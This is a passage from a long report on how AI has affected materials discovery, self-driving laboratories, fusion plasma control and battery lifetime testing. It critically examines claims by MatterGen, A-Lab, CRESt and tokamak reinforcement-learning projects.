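Juelsholt did not contact the Microsoft team before publishing, and his paper includes no reply from them. The team had already acknowledged the general problem in a preprint, *MatterGen* (2023), which noted that one generated crystal looked like an ordered version of a known alloy. A later article, Microsoft's *MatterGen*, describes a new matching algorithm that treats two ordered crystals as the same material if they are versions of one disordered structure. The algorithm did not prevent the tantalum compound from passing as new.

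Juelsholt has the better case on novelty. Even if the sample had the predicted proportions, it would be a new composition in a well-known series, and the earlier compound is stiffer, with a bulk modulus of 181 GPa. The experiment does show that MatterGen can propose something close to a real compound with roughly the requested stiffness. But if a specialist has to check every proposal against decades of literature, that takes up some of the time saved in generating them.

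### From 32 million candidates to one electrolyte

Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory searched for a solid electrolyte for batteries. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports how many candidates remained after each step of the search.

| Step | Candidates left |
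|---|---|
| Swap ions in known crystals, using 54 elements | 32,598,079 |
| Keep those that an interatomic potential predicts to be stable | 589,609 |
| Require enough lithium and good electrical insulation | 8,795 |
| Require resistance to the voltages inside a battery | 583 |
| Check stability with DFT and require mobile lithium ions in simulations | 147 |
| Exclude costly elements and materials that are too stiff or dense | 23 |

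The calculations took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines. Eighteen of the 23 finalists had compositions that nobody had reported before.

The researchers tried to make four compounds in the laboratory. Three had passed every filter, and the other was a predicted new arrangement of a known compound, Li₃YCl₆. Their attempts to make the three that contained lithium but no sodium all produced the familiar form of Li₃YCl₆. The one with sodium, Na₂LiYCl₆, produced an X-ray pattern that matched the prediction. It had the structure of a known sodium compound, Na₃YCl₆, with lithium in place of a third of the sodium.

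The new compound conducted ions about 37 times better than Na₃YCl₆ at 100 °C. However, simulations had predicted a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at room temperature, and the measured value was only 0.0022 mS/cm even at 100 °C, where ions move much more easily. A rough extrapolation from the measured effect of temperature puts the room-temperature value several thousand times below the prediction. Battery developers usually want about 1 mS/cm, so the compound conducts far too poorly to be a practical electrolyte, although the team considers the series worth developing.

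The filters may also have removed better materials. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues point out that most known solid electrolytes, including two of the best-studied ones, would have failed their voltage test. They also excluded disordered crystals from the start because DFT cannot easily handle them, yet many of the fastest lithium conductors are disordered. A faster search with the same filters would miss the same kinds of materials.

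Microsoft's two projects attempted eight compounds and reported success with two, one of which was probably not new. Eight attempts are too few to estimate a general success rate, particularly since experts hand-picked the compounds.

### Why promising crystals fail

Disorder is probably the most common problem. Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues trained a model on experimental crystal structures to predict which compounds would be disordered. Its predictions suggest that 80–84% of GNoME's stable crystals would be disordered, according to *Nature*. A disordered compound may still be possible to make, but it may not be new, and its properties may differ from those predicted. Critics raised a similar objection to the results of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley.

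Temperature is a large part of the reason. Standard DFT calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, but chemists often make crystals in furnaces, where random arrangements have an advantage because there are so many of them. If two elements mix in equal amounts, the advantage is kT ln 2 per mixed atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, that is about 76 meV. Arranging two very similar elements in an orderly way lowers the energy only a little, so they will usually mix at that temperature.

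DFT also makes errors. When Merchant and colleagues rechecked GNoME's crystals with a more accurate functional, 84% of those with two or three elements and 87% of those with four still came out as stable. Roughly one in seven of these predictions depended on the choice of functional. DFT is particularly error-prone for gases. One of GNoME's entries, TbSmF₃₀, contains whole fluorine molecules, and Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that DFT gave the wrong energy for fluorine gas.

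Even if the energy is correct, a chemist still has to work out how to make the compound. The ingredients may react to form something else first, as happened with the three lithium compounds in the Microsoft search. Some models predict whether a compound can be made, but Schlesinger and Bartel point out that they are hard to test, because a failed attempt does not prove that every other method would fail. In a talk on generative AI for materials, Szymanski (2025) contrasted 485 papers with a single experimental validation.

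### Prediction in 2026

Researchers now routinely use generative models. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026), for example, used MatterGen to generate oxides of hafnium and zirconium for electronics. The researchers requested crystals about 100 meV per atom above the hull, because the form with the useful electrical behaviour typically lies about 50 meV above the most stable one. A search limited to compounds on the hull would have missed it. This task is narrower than searching the whole periodic table and suits AI better. Cubuk similarly said in Latitude Media's *The case for using AI to refine existing materials* (2024) that AI may be better at improving known materials than at finding new ones, because predictions become less reliable far from the training data.

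Researchers now use universal potentials for much of the early filtering. Zeni and colleagues used one, MatterSim, to relax and rank structures before running DFT. Benchmarks for these models mostly measure how closely they reproduce DFT. Matbench Discovery, a public ranking, tests how well they identify crystals that are stable according to DFT. A model with a perfect score would still share DFT's errors and its difficulty with disorder. Schlesinger and Bartel propose a way to test predictions of whether a compound can be made. Their test doesn't require a list of compounds known to be impossible to make, and it would bring benchmarks closer to what laboratories need.

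AI agents can also run simulations from start to finish. GNoME already used software that submitted DFT calculations and repaired common failures, but people had set the procedure in advance. An agent can choose the method and decide from the results what to calculate next. This mainly saves researchers' time, and it lets chemists without much training in simulation do work that used to require a specialist. Lookman and colleagues expect materials research to need people less as such systems improve. But an agent that models crystals as perfectly ordered will produce the same error as GNoME and MatterGen, however well it runs the software.

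A system needs results from real experiments, including failures, to correct such mistakes. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), a review of AI for solid electrolytes, notes that the Microsoft search used the laboratory only at the end, to confirm candidates. It recommends feeding experimental results back into the models, so that the failure of three lithium compounds, for instance, would change which compounds the system proposes next.

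## Can automated laboratories make and test what AI proposes?

Robots can now make and test some of the materials that AI proposes. They handle from about ten to about a thousand samples a day, depending on the chemistry. They are worse at identifying what they have made. The team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported 41 successes in 2023. It has since cut the number to 36 and explained that the materials it called "new" were not necessarily new to science.

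A-Lab is an autonomous laboratory in which software plans the experiments, robots run them, and the results, including failures, guide the next round. In Microsoft's search for a battery electrolyte, failed attempts did not help to choose the next ones.

### The closed loop

The loop starts with a model that predicts the result of an experiment, such as the yield at a given furnace temperature, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A rule uses both numbers to choose the next experiment. Robots carry it out, instruments measure the product, and the software updates the model before the rule chooses again. This way of choosing experiments is usually called Bayesian optimisation.

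A common rule is to pick the experiment with the highest expected improvement (EI). This is the average amount by which a new result should beat the best one so far, counting any worse result as zero:

EI(x) = (μ − f*) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) ÷ σ

Here x is the proposed setting, μ is the yield the model predicts there, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction (its standard deviation), and f* is the best yield so far. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. EI is high where the model predicts a good yield or where its prediction is very uncertain.

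Suppose a chemist wants to find the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield of a powder. Runs at 700 °C and 900 °C have given yields of 20% and 50%. The table shows what a simple model would predict for four other temperatures. The model starts with an estimate of 35%, give or take 20 points, at every temperature, and assumes that temperatures within about 150 °C of each other give similar yields. All the figures are illustrative.

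| Temperature | Predicted yield, round 1 | EI, round 1 | Predicted yield, round 2 | EI, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 °C | 35.0 ± 6.0% | 0.0 | 31.2 ± 4.3% | 0.0 |
| 1,000 °C | 51.9 ± 11.2% | 5.5 | 62% (measured) | – |
| 1,100 °C | 44.7 ± 18.0% | 4.8 | 58.8 ± 8.8% | 2.1 |
| 1,200 °C | 38.3 ± 19.8% | 3.4 | 47.7 ± 16.8% | 1.8 |

In round 1 the rule picks 1,000 °C, and the run yields 62%. The predictions for 800 °C and 1,200 °C were almost the same, but 1,200 °C had a much higher EI because no run had been close to that temperature.

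The new result raises the predictions for the hotter settings and the yield they have to exceed. In round 2 the rule picks 1,100 °C. The predicted yield there is slightly below 62%, but the prediction is uncertain enough that the actual yield has a fair chance of being higher. If the run yields 57%, the best temperature is probably a little above 1,000 °C, and the next rounds can test that range in smaller steps.

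A chemist plotting the results by hand could do about as well as the software on this problem. The software becomes much more useful when ten or twelve variables affect one another, because nobody can draw a graph with that many.

### How much faster is the loop?

Researchers measure the benefit with an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the baseline needs ÷ experiments the loop needs

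A self-driving laboratory's acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the number the laboratory needs to reach the same performance. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published factors and found a median of 6 and a range from 1.3 to 100. Only about 40% of the 111 studies of self-driving laboratories in its search had tried to benchmark performance.

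The most common baseline was random sampling, which is weak because chemists don't choose recipes at random. Random sampling needs 69 experiments for an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% of recipes. Suppose a loop finds one after 12 experiments. Its acceleration factor is then about 6, but against a good chemist who would have needed 16, the same loop's factor is only 1.3.

The few comparisons with people suggest a more modest gain, at least on easy problems. Adesiji and colleagues describe a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature in which experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. Another test compared software with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the software overtook them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the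 chemists found them.

The acceleration factor also depends on the choice of target. One project used a loop to design tough structures and compared it with a grid search, which tests evenly spaced designs. The factor was 18 when the target was the grid search's best result, and 56 when the target was the loop's best result.

An acceleration factor counts experiments, so it leaves out the time robots save by running each one sooner. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimates that automation allows five to ten times more experiments than people could practically do by hand (AZoM, *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*, 2026). Multiplying that by the median factor of 6 gives a 30- to 60-fold gain in speed. This is consistent with Argonne National Laboratory's estimate that such platforms could make discovery tens to hundreds of times faster (AZoM, *Smart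 Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material*, 2026). Using the factor of 1.3 from the temperature test instead gives a gain of only 7 to 13 times.

Some comparisons between automated and conventional laboratories lack a proper baseline. Rainbow, a robotic laboratory at North Carolina State University, makes tiny light-emitting crystals called quantum dots and can run up to 1,000 experiments a day. In NC State's *speeding up scientific discovery* (2026), the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani equates one day of this work with about seven years of academic literature. But the seven years include time that research groups spent on other projects, writing and waiting for publication, and the one day excludes the time it took to build Rainbow.

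### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The corrected version reports 36 of 57 and replaces "novel" in the title with "inorganic".

The team picked targets that were missing from the main catalogue of experimental crystals and that DFT predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Machine-learning models trained on 33,343 published recipes then proposed a heating temperature and, by analogy with similar compounds, up to five recipes for each target. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer.

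A diffractometer measures how strongly a powder scatters X-rays at each angle. This pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged. Neural networks compared each pattern with those of known and predicted structures. Other software then used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A-Lab recorded a success if the target made up more than half of the sample.

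After a failed synthesis, A-Lab used active learning based on thermodynamics instead of expected improvement. The method assumes that solids react two at a time, and it avoids intermediate compounds that leave little energy to drive the final reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, the original route left 8 meV per atom for that reaction. A-Lab found another route that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

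A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target, and only 30% worked. Thirty of the 36 confirmed compounds came from recipes based on published work, and active learning accounted for only six. Most of the success came from drawing on the literature and trying several plausible recipes quickly.

Robert Palgrave, who also criticised Google DeepMind's crystal predictions, raised doubts about A-Lab within days of publication. He and Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then led a detailed reanalysis, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The reanalysis covered all 43 claimed products (the original 41 and two that the A-Lab team had finished by hand). It found errors in 35 of the 36 in which the target supposedly made up most of the sample, and some compounds had more than one error.

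| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Five of the compounds contained lead, antimony and one other metal. The predictions gave antimony and the other metal separate positions in the crystal, but chemists in the 1980s had reported versions with the two mixed at random. In one of the five, the other metal was tin, which has one electron fewer per atom than antimony. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the measurement could hardly have shown whether the tin and antimony were ordered or mixed. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

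Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already replied that a person could certainly do it better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it does little to support the claim to have found dozens of novel materials, which depends on identifying them correctly.

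In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues state that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. Outside experts reviewed this reanalysis.

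The 36 confirmed compounds differ from the 36 in Leeman and colleagues' table of errors, which included the two compounds finished by hand and the one that the correction removed. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues asked whether A-Lab had made the ordered compound that the computer predicted.

The critics were right about novelty. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. A-Lab does seem to have made most of its target compositions, at about two a day, from recipes it worked out by analogy. A laboratory that can do this would save chemists a lot of time, but someone would still have to check whether the product is new.

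### Catalyst laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Catalysts suit autonomous laboratories better than new crystals do, because a robot can directly measure how well a catalyst works. A disordered alloy that is a good catalyst is useful even if a computer model predicted an ordered one.

CRESt, a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searches for catalysts made of many elements. Its team published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Basic Bayesian optimisation only varies the proportions of elements that someone has already chosen, as Ju Li, one of CRESt's developers, explains in MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*. CRESt can choose from up to 20 ingredients, which gives too many combinations to search directly. So its software uses published papers to describe each recipe as a long list of numbers, compresses these lists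 into a few dimensions and runs Bayesian optimisation there. After each round, the software feeds the measurements and the researchers' comments to a large language model and redraws the search space.

Over three months, CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst, made of eight elements, was for a fuel cell that runs on formate, a salt. It delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Part of this gain comes from using cheaper metals, which is a legitimate goal for a catalyst. In a working cell, the catalyst produced a record power density with a quarter of the precious metal in earlier devices. The comparison with palladium is between two materials, so it does not show how long a human team would have taken to find the better one.

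Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery* (2026) describes a platform that researchers in Taiwan and the United States built to find catalysts that release hydrogen from water. The search covered 12 variables: the concentrations of ten elements, the voltage and the time. The researchers first ran about 600 experiments to train the model. Five autonomous campaigns then added 120 each, bringing the total to about 1,200 recipes in roughly 3,000 hours, or 125 days. The researchers estimate that the same work would have taken at least 600 days by hand.

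That is about five times as many experiments per day. The figure excludes any benefit from choosing better experiments, since it assumes that people would have run the same 1,200. The researchers then remeasured the best recipes by hand. One needed only 39 millivolts (mV) of extra voltage to drive the reaction at a low current, and another needed 198 mV at a current 25 times higher. The model also estimates which pairs of variables affect each other near each good recipe, and chemists can test those estimates afterwards.

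Flex-Cat, an automated laboratory at North Carolina State University, tests catalysts for an industrial reaction that turns propylene into aldehydes, which are used to make plastics and solvents. The reaction can produce straight or branched aldehydes, and manufacturers usually want only one of the two. According to NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, Flex-Cat ran 680 experiments in 2-millilitre reactors. It combined a rhodium catalyst with 16 ligands, molecules that attach to the metal and change how it behaves.

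Flex-Cat searched for the best conditions for each product, then for catalysts that could switch between products. It found combinations that worked more than 2.5 times as fast, and ligands that favoured a different product when the conditions changed. The researchers confirmed the best candidates in 20-millilitre reactors, which suggests the results were not peculiar to tiny vessels, although a chemical plant is far larger. Eastman, a chemical company that makes such products, paid for the work.

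Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI are start-ups that want to turn closed-loop research into a business. So far their announcements are mainly about plans, laboratories and investment. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports that Liam Fedus, a co-founder of Periodic Labs, argued in October 2026 that AI should move into the laboratory now that it has done so well in mathematics. He may be right about where research should go, but he was not presenting a result. None of the three companies appears to have published a full list of targets with the failures and raw measurements. A-Lab published this information, and other chemists used it to find A-Lab's errors.

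### What people still do

A-Lab's staff load the powders and crucibles by hand and clean the sample holders when the clean ones run out. They restrict the lab to chemistry its robots can handle. Of 432 candidate compounds, only 146 were stable in air. The team had already excluded toxic and radioactive elements, as well as sulfides, a family that includes some of the best solid electrolytes for batteries.

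Some of A-Lab's failures could be fixed with ordinary laboratory skills. Slow reactions held back 11 of its 17 failed targets, a problem chemists normally deal with by regrinding the powder and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature. A-Lab's software could not specify these steps. When the researchers did them themselves, they obtained two more compounds.

People also regularly have to fix equipment faults. Over a year and a half, A-Lab's stations had an average fault rate of about 3.9%. If a sample runs that risk at each of the three stations it passes through, someone will have to step in for about one sample in nine. People can fix one station while the others keep running, but somebody has to be available.

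An unnoticed fault is worse, because the model learns from a bad measurement. The CRESt team found early on that poor reproducibility was limiting its active learning. It added cameras and AI models that can detect when a pipette has moved something out of place or when a sample is a millimetre out of shape. Acting on some of the models' suggestions made the results more consistent, but people still did most of the debugging, according to MIT News.

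AI agents are starting to take over some of the preparation for automated experiments. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an experimental plan into instructions for a robot. The laboratory's AutoLabs software, which uses an OpenAI model, does this quickly. On a short project, this could save more time than choosing experiments more cleverly.

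Interpreting an ambiguous measurement is harder to automate. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until AI can handle atoms that share positions in a crystal, a knowledgeable person has to work out what a laboratory has made. Better software will help, but four of A-Lab's results remained inconclusive even after people had examined the X-ray patterns. Cases like these require other instruments, such as electron microscopes.

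More informative measurements would also help the software. A-Lab currently measures only what goes into the furnace and what comes out. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a new furnace system will track each reaction as it happens. Researchers could then see where a synthesis went wrong, instead of inferring it from the final product.

People also choose the goal. The catalyst platform in Taiwan and the United States minimised the voltage needed at one current, and the A-Lab team decided which compounds were worth making. A loop that optimises one number can easily find a catalyst that performs well for an hour and then degrades, or one that no factory could make at a reasonable price. Researchers can add durability or cost to the target, but first they must know which matters for the product and find a way to measure it quickly.

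## What has AI added to energy research?

AI has shortened some important steps in energy research, such as designing a controller for a fusion experiment or finding out how long a battery will last. It also helps engineers get more out of existing equipment. But there is still no fusion power plant, and a quicker battery test does not by itself make batteries improve faster.

### Fusion: keeping a plasma in shape

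Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from its walls.

A plasma with a tall, narrow cross-section keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts slightly upwards, the magnetic forces push it further up. In one experiment on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, this instability grew at a rate of 1.4 kHz, so a small drift would almost triple in about 0.7 milliseconds. The controller has to correct the drift by changing the voltages on a set of magnetic coils, and each coil affects several features of the plasma at once.

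Engineers normally calculate the coil currents in advance and then design separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. These controllers usually work well, but experts have to do a lot of redesign for a new target shape.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced most of this with a single neural network. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns which actions score well. The method had four steps:

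1. The researchers wrote a reward, a formula that scores how close the plasma is to the desired shape, position and current.
2. The network controlled a simulated tokamak, and training adjusted the network to raise its expected future reward.
3. The simulation varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance and included sensor noise and delays, so the network could not rely on one exact version of the machine.
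4. The researchers froze the network and ran it on the real tokamak without further tuning.

A second network, larger than the controller, estimated the future reward of each action. It was used only during training, so the controller could be small enough to command all 19 coils of the real tokamak 10,000 times a second.

In a basic test, the typical errors were 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes (kA) in its current, within the researchers' targets of 2 cm and 5 kA. The same method produced controllers for several unusual shapes, and one controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could probably have done this too, though only with a great deal of work. The main gain was therefore in design effort, but they did not quantify the time saved.

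### Avoiding a tear

Even a well-shaped plasma can become unstable. The magnetic field in a tokamak forms nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion, which keep the hot core apart from the cooler edge. In a tearing instability, these surfaces break and the plasma loses heat. This often leads to a disruption, in which the plasma collapses. In ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, even a few disruptions could permanently damage the parts that face the plasma.

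Higher pressure produces more fusion but tends to make tearing more likely. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to balance the two on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. An existing model predicted the plasma's pressure and its risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

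where β is the predicted pressure on a standard scale, T is the predicted risk of tearing from 0 to 1, and k is the highest risk the researchers would accept. Suppose k is 0.5. A plasma with a pressure of 2.0 and a risk of 0.4 earns a reward of 2.0, while one with a pressure of 2.3 and a risk of 0.6 earns −0.1. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure only while the risk stays under the limit. It did so by adjusting the power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape.

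| Control method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable, but at a lower pressure |
| AI, risk limit 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds |
| AI, risk limit 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| AI, risk limit 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, but with a higher risk of tearing |

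The most cautious AI controller failed because its training simulation left out the minimum beam power that operators had set. The prediction model could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the heating, but the beams were already at that minimum.

Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. One discharge at each setting shows that the method can work, but a power company would want to know how often it fails, and measuring that would take many more discharges.

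### From single demonstrations to regular use

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that works directly from DIII-D's magnetic sensors, whereas the standard system first uses the sensor readings to reconstruct the plasma's shape. Training a new controller took less than 24 hours on a small computer cluster, and the controllers reached their targets from the first discharge. The better of the two final versions usually kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm.

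An earlier version of the controller let the plasma's outer edge move much closer to the wall when heating was stronger than in the reference discharge. The researchers improved on it by including measured temperatures and densities in the training. Each controller works with only one wiring arrangement of the coils, and operators sometimes change the wiring to produce a different shape. A day of training is quick, but calculating an acceleration factor would also require knowing how long engineers take to tune a conventional controller for the same shape.

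Most machine-learning controllers have been one-off projects. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a shared framework built to make them easier to deploy. PACMAN checks the sensor data, runs the models and limits the commands that reach the machine. It has supported nine experiments, including controllers for tearing and for the plasma's rotation and density. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither. This is meant to protect the machine, although Rothstein and colleagues note that doing nothing can be more dangerous. PACMAN is also too slow to control sudden vertical movements of the plasma, which can develop in less than a millisecond.

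A team at MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, kept the conventional controller and used AI to update it. The controller relies on "virtual circuits", combinations of coil currents that change one feature of the plasma and leave the others alone. Suppose an extra 1 kA in coil A moves the plasma's outer edge by 2 cm and its lowest point by 1 cm, while an extra 1 kA in coil B moves the edge by 1 cm and the lowest point by 2 cm. Adding 2 kA to A and taking 1 kA from B moves the edge by 3 cm and leaves the lowest point where it was. (These figures are illustrative.)

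The right combination of coil currents changes as the plasma changes. Experts usually prepare a timetable of virtual circuits before each discharge, but the plasma may not develop as planned. Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, used neural networks to predict how the shape would respond to each coil, and calculated new circuits about every 5 milliseconds.

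Four discharges used the same trained networks. The first held a constant plasma shape to its planned end. The second followed the requested changes until a safety system stopped it, apparently for an unrelated reason. In the third, the plasma reached an elongated shape that is hard to maintain on MAST Upgrade, but then it touched part of the vessel and control was lost, which the simulation run beforehand had not predicted. In the fourth, the networks controlled seven features at once and the discharge lasted the planned second, though control was less smooth.

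Amorisco and colleagues did not have enough machine time to compare their method systematically with the usual one, so it is unclear whether it controlled the plasmas any better. Their method probably reduces the preparation needed for each experiment. It may also reach routine use sooner than a controller made of a single neural network, because operators already understand the system it works within.

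Other researchers use AI to plan discharges. Designing the start of a discharge is largely trial and error, because someone often has to retune the simulated controller after a small change to the plan. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to handle a family of start-ups on a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, so that a designer can specify a plasma and test it in a single run. Of 1,024 requested start-ups, 86% reached the intended type of magnetic configuration and 58% held it to the end. In the highest third of plasma currents, only 28% held it to the end. The researchers think many of those requests were physically impossible or beyond the equipment. If so, the failures would show designers what to avoid.

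Controllers for future tokamaks have to be trained in simulation first because there are no experimental data from those machines. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained one on a simulated plasma the size of ITER's. When they changed the physics model, the controller kept control without retraining. When they biased the measurement of the plasma's energy, it brought the reading back to its target, as a feedback controller should, but with a faulty sensor this would leave the true energy off target. The results come from one training run and have not been tested on a real tokamak.

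### What stands between plasma control and a power plant

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a spinout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-funded company using these tools to develop a commercial fusion plant. CFS had raised $4 billion by August 2026, about 30% of all the capital in the fusion industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Its test machine, SPARC, was still being assembled at that time. Its first power plant, ARC, is due to supply about 400 megawatts of electricity in the early 2030s.

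Google DeepMind is working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) on TORAX, an open-source plasma simulator that can combine several AI models. The partners want to find good ways to run CFS's fusion machine, SPARC, before it starts. According to CFS's *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level*, AI might later help to control the machine in real time and steer the plasma's hot exhaust to avoid overheating the walls. These plans are sensible but have not yet produced results. When Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported the deal, SPARC was due to be fully running in late 2026 or early 2027. In August 2026, CFS still expected to start it within months.

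SPARC's main goal is a Q above 1, where Q is the fusion power divided by the heating power delivered to the plasma. Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, has reached a Q above 1. CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10.

A Q of 1 is far from enough for a power plant. Suppose a plasma needs 50 MW of heating, and the heating equipment uses 100 MW of electricity to supply it. At a Q of 1, fusion adds another 50 MW, for a total of 100 MW of heat. If the plant's turbines turn 40% of that into electricity, they produce 40 MW, less than half of what the heating equipment uses. Under these assumptions, the plant would need a Q of 4 to power its heating equipment, and a higher Q to also run the magnets, pumps and cooling.

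Better plasma control could help to raise Q and prevent damaging disruptions, but several obstacles lie elsewhere:

- **Magnets.** Plasma physicists who reviewed the early plans for SPARC worried mainly about whether CFS could build its superconducting magnets, according to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the company's own blog. CFS tested large prototypes in 2021 and 2024 and has since tested 13 of the production magnets for the main field.
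- **Fuel.** Tritium is radioactive and very scarce, so a power plant will have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium. CFS has joined a British research programme on this, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) announced.
- **Materials.** Fusion produces fast neutrons that gradually damage the walls. Finding out how a material stands up to years of this requires a strong source of neutrons and a lot of patience.
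- **Cost.** A plant that works also has to run reliably, allow robots to replace its radioactive parts and sell electricity at a price people will pay.

SPARC's schedule has so far depended on building magnets and assembling the machine, so better control software could not have brought its first plasma forward by much. The software should matter more once SPARC is running. Time on a tokamak is scarce, as the MAST Upgrade team found, and a controller that works on the first attempt leaves more time for physics. AI has sped up some steps in fusion research and may yet save years of experiments, but the rest of the plant still has to be built and tested.

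### Batteries: predicting a lifetime in a few days

Battery developers need to know how many times a cell can be charged and emptied before it wears out. The usual test repeats the cycle until the cell has lost 20% of its capacity, which can take months or years. Capacity may hardly change during the first hundred cycles, so early measurements of it give little indication of which cells will fail early.

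Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, found a better early sign. As a cell empties, its voltage falls, and a graph can show how much charge it has delivered by the time it reaches each voltage. The researchers compared this curve at cycle 10 and cycle 100:

ΔQ(V) = Q₁₀₀(V) − Q₁₀(V)

Here Q₁₀(V) and Q₁₀₀(V) are the charge the cell has delivered by the time its voltage falls to V in cycles 10 and 100. If ΔQ varies a lot from one voltage to another, the cell is already changing inside and will probably wear out sooner. The team tested 124 lithium-ion cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. The team's best model used data from the first 100 cycles to predict the lifetimes of cells outside its training data, with an average error of 9.1%.

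Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, used this kind of prediction to look for ways to charge a cell in ten minutes without wearing it out too quickly. The 224 candidate protocols differed in how the current changed during charging. The software ran a batch of short tests, predicted the cells' lifetimes, and used Bayesian optimisation to choose the next batch. It found protocols with long lifetimes in 16 days, whereas testing every candidate until the cells wore out would have taken more than 500.

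That is a more than 30-fold saving, from running fewer and shorter tests. The gain over normal practice is probably smaller, because the baseline assumes running all 224 protocols to the end, whereas a good engineer would drop those that looked bad early on. The result is still strong, because lifetime tests are one of the slow physical steps that a computer search for new materials does not speed up.

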